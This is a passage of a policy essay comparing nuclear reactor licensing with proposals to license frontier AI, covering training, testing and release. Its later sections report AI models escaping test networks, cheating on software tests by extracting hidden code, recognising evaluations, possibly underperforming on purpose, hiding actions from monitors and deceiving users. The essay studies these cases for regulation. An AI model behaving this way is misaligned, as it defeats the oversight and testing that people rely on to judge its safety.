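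Page counts are a poor measure of safety, and some of the old text may have been useless. The Department says it removed only unnecessary requirements and that safety will not suffer. Kathryn Huff, who ran its nuclear office under President Biden, agreed that ALARA deserved another look. The change from "prohibited" to "should" is harder to defend as removing an unnecessary requirement, because a company can now make a discharge that the old order would have forbidden. Christopher Hanson, a former chairman of the NRC, doubted that the cuts would save time, because the detailed requirements had told companies how to comply.

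### Learning by building

Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* argues for the pilot programme. Developers of most complex products build a prototype, find out what is wrong with it and try again. Nuclear companies have often gone straight from calculations to a full-sized plant for a paying customer, so every unsolved problem appeared when it was most expensive to fix. Builders ran into this several times while adding two reactors at Vogtle. A small reactor, unlike a large one, is cheap enough to build solely as a test.

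Regulators can learn from a prototype too. Breakthrough Journal's *Building Nuclear Reactors the Way Ford Builds Trucks* (2026) predicts that the pilot reactors will provide data, operating experience and lessons for licensing. The AEC's advisers wanted roughly the same thing in 1956, when they asked for evidence from a small breeder before the AEC approved a large one near Detroit. Starting with a prototype also fits Collingridge's advice, since a company can take a small test reactor apart and change the design, as Antares has done.

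Critics object mainly to how the Department decides whether a prototype is safe. The Department both promotes nuclear power and approves these reactors, as the AEC did until Congress split it up in 1974, and it had a deadline to meet. In January, around 30 of its experts and a dozen on loan from the NRC were reviewing 11 designs, or about four people for each. Every company could also call on a "Concierge Team" that reports directly to the energy secretary and helps speed up its application. The Department says the team has no authority over the safety reviewers, but a reviewer might still find it hard to delay a project that the secretary's own staff are trying to speed up.

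Guerra and Khlaaf, two safety engineers writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argue that AI companies' demand for electricity is pressuring regulators to approve new reactors on unrealistic schedules. The first reactors did start on time, which rebuts part of their argument, but their concern about regulators' independence remains. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* calls the programme "a massive experiment" in deregulating untested designs, and its nuclear specialist, Edwin Lyman, told NPR (2026) that any reactor, however small, could have a severe accident.

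Lyman's warning applies much more to the coming full-power tests than to those of June and July. Four safe start-ups at almost no power are weak evidence that the Department's reviews were good enough, because the start-ups would probably have been safe even if the reviews had been careless. The start-ups do show that a company can build a test reactor in about a year, which many people had doubted.

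### From test data to a commercial licence

The NRC's October 2026 rule determines how far these tests can count towards a commercial licence. The agency already required the developer of an unconventional reactor to show that its safety features work, either through analysis, tests and experience or by testing a prototype. Under the new rule, as the NRC explains it, the applicant may also cite an earlier authorisation by the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense. The applicant must identify how that authorisation meets each NRC requirement it is cited for. If the design, site, hazards or safety assumptions have changed since then, the applicant must show that the new version complies too.

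Executive Order 14300 had called on the NRC to look only at new risks and not revisit those the other departments had already addressed, but the final rule keeps the NRC's independent review. FedScoop reports that some commenters on the draft were still worried because the departments accept different levels of risk and have different containment requirements.

Their worry applies to some kinds of evidence more than others. A temperature measured in a test reactor is equally useful whoever authorised the test, provided the instruments were sound. An authorisation is a judgment that the reactor was safe enough under the Department's orders for a short test, often on a remote government site. The NRC can safely save time by reusing the measurements, but if it reuses the judgment, it could license a commercial plant near a town under a standard the Department wrote for experiments.

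Last Energy may be an early example. Its Texas pilot has the same full-scale core as the 20-megawatt plant it hopes to sell, so the test data should apply well to the commercial design. But the company wants to install its commercial plants in clusters near data centres and factories, and tests of a single reactor on a university research campus can't show what happens when several are installed side by side.

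## What an AI licence would cover and when it would apply

A reactor licence names an operator, a design and a site, and the operator needs it before starting the chain reaction. Lawmakers have no settled pattern for licensing frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. They have to decide what the licence covers, when a company needs it and who grants it.

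*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the making of a model into three stages. A company first gets access to a cluster of thousands of specialised chips. It then trains the model, which begins as random numbers, called weights, and becomes capable by working through huge amounts of data. Anyone with the trained weights and enough computing power can run the model. Finally, the company deploys the model, usually by letting customers use it over the internet. Some companies publish the weights instead, and anyone can then download and modify these "open-weight" models.

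A government could require a licence at any or all of these stages. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers.

### The first proposals

At a U.S. Senate subcommittee hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed creating an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. The agency could take the licence away from a company that broke its safety standards.

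*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out the options in more detail. Some of its 24 contributors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which a licensing law would regulate. The paper argues that licensing would be justified only for activities that could cause large-scale harm and that milder rules could not control. It also suggests that licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023. Models have become far more capable since then, so that judgement is little guide to the models of 2026.

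*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) proposes a fuller scheme modelled on the FAA's certification of aircraft. Before training a large model, a company would need an authorisation recording its timetable, its forecast of the model's abilities and the agreed security measures. During training, the regulator would set the standard case by case, writing a list of requirements for each model as the FAA wrote special conditions for the 787's batteries. The company would plan an experiment to test each requirement. If the finished model met them all, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" with conditions on its use.

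Salvador argues that aircraft certification works, citing a count of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That count excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which happened abroad.

### The model, the company or the use

Salvador's scheme would apply to any model whose training needed more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. According to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), 10^26 FLOP (100 trillion trillion steps) had become a standard threshold for extra scrutiny. Such a threshold is attractive because a company can estimate its computation before training, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

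Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that computation is a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the usual computation threshold but could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics by reasoning for longer before it answered. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count the computation used in failed training runs or to generate artificial training data.

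A law could instead require a licence for any model with a dangerous ability, but companies would then have a reason not to look for such abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate companies rather than models, such as those that spend more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. They leave open how strict the rules should be, from simple disclosure to supervision like that of a nuclear plant.

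Regulating the company avoids the question of when a modified model becomes a new one. It also covers dangers that no single model presents. Suppose a company has a very capable agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a weaker model that does. Each might pass a review separately, but together they could be dangerous. A company can also fail to stop a rival from stealing an important algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems, and a review of its models would miss both.

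Companies might try to escape a spending threshold by splitting into smaller firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected firms as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that evasion would be obvious. But if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models, a spending threshold would miss many of the small firms that matter, and they admit they have no very good answer to this.

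AI licensing could cover both the company and the model. Britain's nuclear regulator assesses whether an organisation can manage safety before granting it a site licence, then controls each stage of the project through hold points. An AI regulator could similarly license the company and require it to obtain consent at particular stages of a model's development.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* combines several objects in one scheme. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, would require a training licence for models above 10^25 FLOP, a computing licence for data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second, and an application licence for companies that build products on a licensed model. A data centre that just reached the computing threshold would need

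10^25 / 10^17 = 10^8 seconds

or more than three years at full speed, to train a model that reached the training threshold. A widely used AI chip, Nvidia's H100, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a cluster of about 100 chips would need a licence. That would probably include many organisations with no plans to train a frontier model.

The application licence would require developers to declare the purpose and industry of each product, with automatic approval for products similar to existing ones. A general-purpose model has so many uses that the system could become very large. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a 2025 Texas bill on high-risk uses of AI, which by their reading could have required a small business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media.

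### Before release, or earlier

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, proposes making the main decision just before release. No company could release a frontier model to the public in the United States until the model had passed an independent review. Organisations that defend critical infrastructure could get the model earlier. Decisions to block or release a model would be temporary and reversible as far as possible.

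A release licence disrupts a company least, because its researchers can keep working during the review. But the model already exists by then, and thieves may have copied it. Anderljung and colleagues point out that companies also let paid testers and their own staff use models before release, and may never release some of them. For these reasons, Anderljung and colleagues also suggested a development licence, which would set security conditions and require a risk assessment before each new training run.

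An AI company's internal use of a model can be riskier than its customers' use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that companies often give researchers "helpful-only" versions, which try to comply with any request. An internal model may also be able to change the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Rules that apply only when a product reaches the market do not cover this internal use.

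Testing can cause harm too. Suppose a company tests how well its AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, can perform cyberattacks. If the agents find a way out of the test network, they could break into another company's computers before the developer has even applied to release them. Kwon and Casper warn that several AI systems working together can behave in ways that none of them would alone, so earlier tests of a single agent might not reveal the danger.

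A release licence would not prevent a break-in of this kind. It might even require the evaluation, because a regulator cannot easily judge whether a model would help attackers without watching it attempt attacks. In 1955, the EBR-I reactor partly melted during a comparable test of its instability.

For an AI agent, then, "before operation" may have to mean before the company tests it with network access. There are precedents for licensing tests. Anderljung and colleagues mention that experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate for test flights and must fly under restrictions. The NIH guidelines of 1976 set containment levels for experiments with recombinant DNA, although nobody knew how dangerous the modified bacteria were. An AI regulator could likewise inspect the containment around a test before it knew much about the model. The regulator itself would have to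 try to breach that containment, since a company may wrongly believe that its agents are isolated.

Testing a model without any network connection resembles the zero-power tests of the new American reactors. It is much safer than real operation but reveals less about how the system would behave in normal use. The regulator would therefore need at least one more hold point, where the company would present its results from the isolated tests and ask to give the model wider access.

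Companies run tests constantly, so requiring consent for each one would be impractical. A regulator could instead approve a test facility and its procedures, and require fresh consent only for a much more capable model or new kinds of access.

Belfield would phase in a requirement for companies to get approval before training. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs. As models became more dangerous, they would have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps a safety case, and eventually get permission for each run, as rocket companies do for launches. A separate decision on release would come later. This would give officials time to learn, but it depends on them recognising when notification is no longer enough.

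A regulator deciding whether to approve a model before training also has to rely on forecasts of what the model will be able to do. It can inspect security and containment in advance, so approval at this stage is better suited to checking those than to judging the model itself.

After approval, the regulator would still need to know what the company was doing with its models. Kwon and Casper warn that companies can alter internal models continuously, without the versions and release dates that would prompt a new review. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report on the capabilities, use, safeguards and management of their internal models. Such reports could help the regulator decide when to reopen an approval.

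### An agency, a private evaluator or a court

Smith considers placing an American licensing authority in the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy, or a new agency created by Congress. Commerce already evaluates AI models and controls chip exports, while Energy has national laboratories and experience with nuclear secrets. ControlAI prefers an independent commission with members from both parties and funding from the companies it regulates.

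Sexton considers giving the job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Department of Commerce office that tests models that developers submit voluntarily. CAISI has a budget of $15 million, and he thinks it needs at least $100 million a year. He also worries about political interference and about speed, because companies release new models every few months and agencies can take years to decide.

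Sexton's example of interference is an export-control order of 12 June 2026, which effectively suspended access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had found a way round the model's safeguards and told officials. The government later lifted the restrictions without saying what had changed. Sexton points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable, received very different treatment. The American government can evidently already block access to a model, and a licensing law could at least require it to apply published criteria and give reasons.

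Alternatively, the government could license private evaluators, known as independent verification organisations, to check the companies' models and procedures. They might work faster than an agency and be harder for a president to control. But the AI companies would pay them, much as steamboat owners paid their inspectors after 1838, which would create a conflict of interest. A regulator could reduce this conflict by collecting the fees itself and choosing which evaluator examined each company. Someone would also have to decide before release whether to block a model. Sexton objects that the plans now before Congress require neither the evaluator nor the government to do this.

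A court can also be the gatekeeper, if the law lets companies release models unless a judge forbids it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a 1979 case in which the American government asked a judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge agreed, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published related information. A judge has the independence that Sexton wants, but would hear only the cases that officials brought, and the government would bear the burden of proof. Courts seem better suited to reviewing an authority's decisions, as German courts do with reactor licences.

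### How far the comparison with reactors goes

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, asked what makes prior approval work for drugs, and whether the same conditions hold for frontier AI. A drug regulator deals with a definite product, usually a molecule, and with a manageable number of known companies. It knows most of the ways a drug can do harm, such as liver damage, and has established methods for measuring that harm. It can see when a company runs a trial, and companies find it hard to develop and sell a medicine in secret.

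AI meets some of these conditions better than others. The companies that train frontier models are few and well known, but cheaper methods could change that. Regulators do not know all the ways a model could do harm, and testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Even drug regulators struggle once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had completed only 26 of 85 promised follow-up studies. They leave open the possibility of approval for AI, since better tests and new institutions could help it meet the conditions.

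Reactors meet the conditions even more easily than drugs do, because an inspector can visit a reactor and its owner cannot quickly copy it. However, a thief who copies an AI model's weights can run the model anywhere with enough chips, beyond the reach of the authority that licensed the original. Reactor licensing also depends on the site, because the number of people living nearby and the size of possible tsunamis affect the risk, but people may use the same AI model in a hospital, a bank and a criminal's flat on the same day.

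Models also change after approval. Engineers can retrain them on new data, connect them to new tools or let them reason for longer. Customers can do some of this too, and if the weights are open they can remove the safeguards. The NRC can require a reactor's owner to get approval for important changes because it knows who the owner is. An AI regulator could require the same of the developer, but not easily of thousands of people who had modified their own copies.

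The comparison with nuclear power works better for training an AI model than for the finished model. Belfield estimates that a very large training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. One to three companies control many of the steps in making advanced chips, whereas the sensitive goods on the nuclear export-control list have 6 to 59 manufacturers each. A government can find a frontier data centre about as easily as a power station, and could license it in a similar way. Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot recall them, just as the makers of PFOA could stop producing the chemical but could not remove it from people's blood.

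### Large companies and new ones

A licence can protect the companies that already have one, because they can afford lawyers and safety staff and may help to write the rules. American drug innovation became more concentrated in large firms as regulation grew. It is therefore reasonable to be suspicious when the head of a leading company asks for licensing.

The usual reply is to set the threshold high. Salvador reported in 2024 that the most capable models already cost more than $100 million to train, and expected the cost to reach $1 billion by 2027. Companies that can pay that much can also afford a safety review. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers that need a licence.

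This reply is less convincing where the law also covers people who build on other companies' models, as ControlAI's application licence does. Established companies would gain a further advantage if the law exempted models already in use, as American law did with existing chemicals in 1976. Holding those models to the same standard, after giving companies time to comply, would avoid that.

### Open-weight models

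Open weights let outside researchers study a model and let small firms adapt it without depending on a large supplier. Many licence conditions would in practice rule out open weights. Smith suggests, for example, that developers monitor how people use their models after deployment, which is impossible when other people run copies on their own machines.

The strongest reason to review open-weight models before release is that nobody can withdraw them afterwards, whereas a company can switch off a faulty model that runs on its own servers. Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting before taking irreversible steps therefore applies to publishing weights. A regulator has good reason to demand more evidence before an open release, and to assume in its tests that users will remove the safeguards.

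The same reasoning supports exempting weaker open models, because a model that adds little to what people can already download does little further harm. A fixed computation threshold would not reliably exempt them. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. An open-weight developer who used that much computation today would need a training licence under ControlAI's scheme, even if the model were far behind the frontier.

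### Freedom of speech

The First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution restricts laws that require permission to speak. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software or the output of a language model counts as speech. Mark and Scher, who favour restrictions on dangerous models, think the amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which give instructions to a machine. They also expect it to protect text that people produce with a model.

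If a licence restricts protected speech, courts usually require clear criteria, a prompt decision and access to a judge, and they put the burden of justifying a refusal on the government. This last requirement would remove much of what distinguishes a licence from other controls, because the government would have to grant the licence when nobody could tell whether a model was safe.

Courts may not require these safeguards if a law regulates speech without regard to its content. The government then need only show that the law serves an important interest and is closely related to it. A rule against models that explain how to make biological weapons looks more like a rule about content, which must be narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think such a rule could survive. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training foreign terrorist groups,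 even in peaceful skills, without proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States.

A hold point before network access should be easier to defend, because it controls what agents can do to other people's computers. Whatever the licence covers, Mark and Scher believe Congress would have to pass a law, since courts are unlikely to let an agency claim so much power under an old statute.

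### Rivals abroad

A country that licenses its own companies cannot stop foreign ones from training similar models. If a foreign company releases a dangerous model, people everywhere may suffer, and the cautious country will have given up part of its lead.

How much of its lead a company loses to licensing depends on when it has to wait for approval. Suppose an American company is six months ahead of its foreign rivals and each approval takes three months. If it needs approval only for release, it can train the next model while it waits. Customers get each model three months later, but the company's research stays six months ahead. If it has to stop work before every training run, it loses three months with each generation of models and has no lead after two generations. Officials could avoid most of this delay by reviewing the plans for the next run while the current one is still going.

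A development licence that required better security could also protect America's lead in AI. A foreign government that steals an American model's weights gets the benefit of the research without paying for it, so better security would slow rival countries as well as criminals.

Belfield proposes an international agency to check that countries regulate frontier training properly, and an agreement to sell the most advanced chips only to countries that pass. The nuclear non-proliferation system works on a similar principle. Belfield accepts that building such institutions could take decades, and the plan would be much less effective if developers learned to train powerful models with fewer chips or with chips made elsewhere.

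## Whether a safety standard for frontier AI can be written now

An authority that licensed frontier models would need a standard that gave it grounds for refusing a license. The standard would have to specify the system and its use, the level of harm the public will tolerate, a test that predicts how the system will behave, and a margin in case the test is wrong. In 2026, an AI company can describe a training run well enough for others to inspect it, but developers have no agreed limit on harm and no test that reliably predicts what a finished model will do in use.

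### A defined system and use

Engineers calculate the risk from a reactor using a complete description of it, so they know what each pump does and can work out what happens when it stops. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that such methods don't transfer to a general-purpose model, because nobody has specified what the model is for. An analyst can't judge the consequences of a wrong answer without knowing whether a nurse or a novelist asked the question. Khlaaf proposed borrowing the "operational design domain" used in automated driving, a list of the roads, speeds and weather in which a maker claims its car is safe. An AI company would state a similar domain for its product and claim safety only within it.

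This argument is strong for everyday errors but weaker for catastrophes, because a company can pick a few catastrophes, such as an engineered epidemic, and assess whether its model would help to cause them without listing every other use. Such an assessment covers only the catastrophes that somebody thought of, and a reactor's safety assessment has the same limit.

The description also includes the number of copies running together. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to mitk.am's *Խուսափելով արհեստական բանականության անվտանգության հետ կապված մղձավանջից* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell told British lawmakers that thousands of communicating agents had produced behaviour no single agent could have managed, while standard evaluations test one system at a time.

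A safety standard is easier to write for training a model than for using it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research in sealed environments, use by OpenAI's staff, and release to customers. OpenAI now thinks the responsible approach is to train frontier models with no live internet access. An inspector could check whether a particular set of computers meets that condition, regardless of the model's eventual capabilities.

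### A tolerated level of harm

British nuclear policy specifies what yearly risk of death is unacceptable. For AI, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds no widely agreed criteria for deciding when a risk becomes intolerable.

Choosing a number would not be difficult in itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has suggested that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likelier than 1 in 5,000 a year. If one accident with 1,000 deaths is as bad as twenty with 50 each, the matching limit for an AI catastrophe is

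1/5,000 × 50/1,000 = 1 in 100,000 a year

With the steeper slope that Farmer chose for reactors, the limit is about 1 in 450,000. It is difficult to show that a company meets either limit, because nobody has the failure rates needed for the calculation. Leonie Koessler and two colleagues therefore proposed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that companies use a risk limit to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions.

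Most developers have adopted capability thresholds without an underlying limit on risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while developing it.

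A risk limit is the maximum tolerable harm, and an activity that exceeds it must stop or change. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which extra precautions apply to a model, so a company can cross it and carry on. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with what its *Safety Systems* page calls "critical cybersecurity capabilities", and the company's framework allowed the release as long as the safeguards were sufficient.

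Suppose that ten groups a year try to use a model to plan a massacre, that its safeguards fail to stop 1 in 100 of them, and that a group with the model's help succeeds 1 time in 100. The yearly frequency is

10 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000

which is a hundred times the limit worked out above. If the company publishes the weights and users strip out the safeguards, the frequency rises to 1 in 10. The model's capability is the same in both cases, so a capability threshold can't tell them apart. A number would have to go into the requirement for safeguards, where OpenAI's framework instead asks the company to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's leaders decide whether it has done so, and can reject the recommendations of their internal advisers, much as the Atomic Energy Commission went against its advisory committee over Fermi 1.

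The thresholds are mostly verbal descriptions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) gives the example of "meaningful uplift" towards a biological weapon, which identifies the right danger but is too vague to enforce consistently. Meta's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reserves its critical level for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. Under that wording, a model might not reach the critical level if another tool already offers the same help.

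This is one version of marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers choose different baselines, including human performance. A baseline that includes the models already on sale also moves. If each new model adds 20% to the existing risk, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the risk is

1.2^10 = 6.2 times

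what it was at the start. Comparing new models with old ones is reasonable when the old ones were safe enough, which is the point that a limit on total risk would settle.

### What a test can prove

Suppose a model could be licensed only if it did something dangerous in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. The rule given earlier for new machines, 3 divided by the failure rate, works for trials as well as for hours. A tester would therefore need about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the model's rate is below the limit. A single failure would raise the number of trials needed to about 47,000.

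A company can afford to run 30,000 short trials, but that may not be enough to show that a model is safe. At the permitted failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a model that carries out a million tasks a day would still fail 100 times a day. Showing a rate below 1 in 100 million would take 300 million trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent. If a tester runs 300 scenarios 100 times each, and the scenario largely decides the outcome, the 30,000 runs provide little more evidence than 300 independent runs would, enough to support a failure rate of about 1 in 100. Attackers add to the problem because they look for failures instead of encountering them by chance. Someone who makes 10,000 varied attempts to get around a safeguard that fails 1 time in 10,000 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

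Above all, the trials must resemble real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts that nobody can test a model in every situation, so the company relies on evaluations in more restricted settings. Many models now recognise those settings as tests. In November 2026 two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real tasks taken from anonymised records of OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models' written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0 to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5% of real tasks.

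All six models behaved worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. How a model interpreted the test seems to explain part of the gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they identified it as being about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material. Hsu and Arnesen matched the test cases to real ones only roughly, and six models is a small sample.

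An earlier study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found the opposite effect. Training had cut the rate of covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model from 13.0% to 0.4%. But covert actions increased when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the models' reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. If test recognition makes some results too good and others too bad, a regulator can't correct for it with a fixed factor.

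Evaluations can still rank models. OpenAI found that models with better scores on the warnings test also tended to behave better in real use. That would support a rule that a new model must do no worse than the last one, but a licence based on a failure rate requires knowing the rate itself. If a tester threw out every trial in which a model mentioned the test, getting 30,000 usable trials would mean running between about 70,000 and 184,000, at the rates Hsu and Arnesen found. This assumes that models always say so when they suspect a test. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and could deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities.

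### Tests that models have outgrown

METR, a non-profit organisation in California, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the test set.

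Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, according to METR's figures of May 2026. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, and METR considers measurements in this range unreliable. The missing upper limit matters for a licence because a regulator wants to know that a model cannot do something dangerous, and tasks that are too easy show only the least that the model can do.

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model's time horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR considered neither figure reliable.

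METR published a new version of its measurements in November, with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models still did poorly where success depends on judgment. For example, METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. Better tasks can therefore make a test useful again for a while, but people have to keep writing new ones.

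Outside testers also have limited access. For its September review of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days and used five tasks. It gathered evidence on whether the model would greatly speed up AI research, and did not set out to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies. A licensing authority would need a tester assigned to verify compliance with thresholds and given enough time to do it.

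### How large a margin would have to be

The 1973 rules on emergency cooling included a 20% margin on decay heat. A sensible margin depends on how wrong the estimate could be. The top of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 was 66/12, or 5.5 times the central estimate. Time horizons have been doubling about every four months, so an error of that size corresponds to

4 × log₂(5.5) = 10 months of progress

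To allow for the uncertainty in the estimate, a regulator would have to impose extra safeguards on models about ten months before the central estimate reached the dangerous level. Companies release new models every few months, so the safeguards would also apply to several models that were probably harmless. A smaller margin would require a more precise test.

Developers rely more on defence in depth. OpenAI combines sealed environments, monitoring and training in good behaviour, but a capable agent can look for gaps in all these layers. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed every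 weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

### Safety cases for AI models

A safety case lets an operator combine imperfect tests with other evidence, which makes it attractive for AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use one to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and three colleagues distinguish four arguments a developer could make: the model cannot cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it from causing one, it is trustworthy enough not to try, or a credible AI adviser judges it safe.

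The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it lacks the ability to cause serious harm, and this argument works for weak models. If a model can't plan an attack even with expert help, its safeguards and how it tends to behave hardly matter. The argument fails once the model gains that ability, and it becomes difficult to make even earlier, when the test tasks are too easy to show what the model can't do.

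In an argument from control, the developer accepts that its model is capable and relies on monitors, restricted permissions and sealed environments to contain it. The developer can test these safeguards directly by having its strongest models try to break out, as OpenAI does. The results are no longer sufficient evidence when a more capable model arrives, because it may escape containment that held earlier models. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it should not rely on sealed environments alone.

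A developer that can no longer argue that its model is incapable of serious harm, or that the model can be controlled, has to show that it would not misuse its abilities. This argument depends on observed behaviour, so it is the one most weakened when a model recognises that it is being tested. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating reassuring in one respect, since monitors had caught it. METR warned that if future models misbehave much less, it may be because they have learned to avoid detection. Good results would then be consistent with both a safer model and a more dangerous one. If the developer relies on an AI adviser, somebody still has to establish that the adviser is trustworthy.

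Anthropic has published sketches of safety cases for very capable models. It considers a mathematical guarantee of safety probably infeasible, and thinks a safety case would ideally conclude with a bound on the probability of catastrophe. A full case could run to hundreds of pages. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call for rethinking the foundations of AI safety cases, and note that a safety case concerns deployment in a given context. Khlaaf's objection therefore applies here too, because a case for a general-purpose model has to specify a context or cover every context.

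### OpenAI's plan for its own training runs

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to reach the internet. On 29 September it published guidelines, "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training". It wrote that documentation for training runs should ideally amount to a safety case, which it called an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that making such a case as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The company resumed training two days later without a finished case.

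The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines, which cover reinforcement learning, the stage at which developers reward a model for completing tasks. They recommend tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested and setting levels at which a run may not proceed. Agents' records should go into storage that nobody can alter, and an alert system should be able to pause a run automatically. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would all have to approve.

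The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought full adoption would be a great improvement, but doubted that a list of good practices would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. This criticism is fair, because a company could follow every item and still have no argument connecting the precautions to a level of risk.

By November OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before moving to each new stage. These reviews resemble hold points, except that the company itself gives the consent. They can lead to a refusal, as when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it deceived users more than its predecessor and went further than its predecessor without permission. The decision rested partly on comparison with an older model, which is the kind of judgment that present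 tests support best.

### Whether licensing can start without a finished standard

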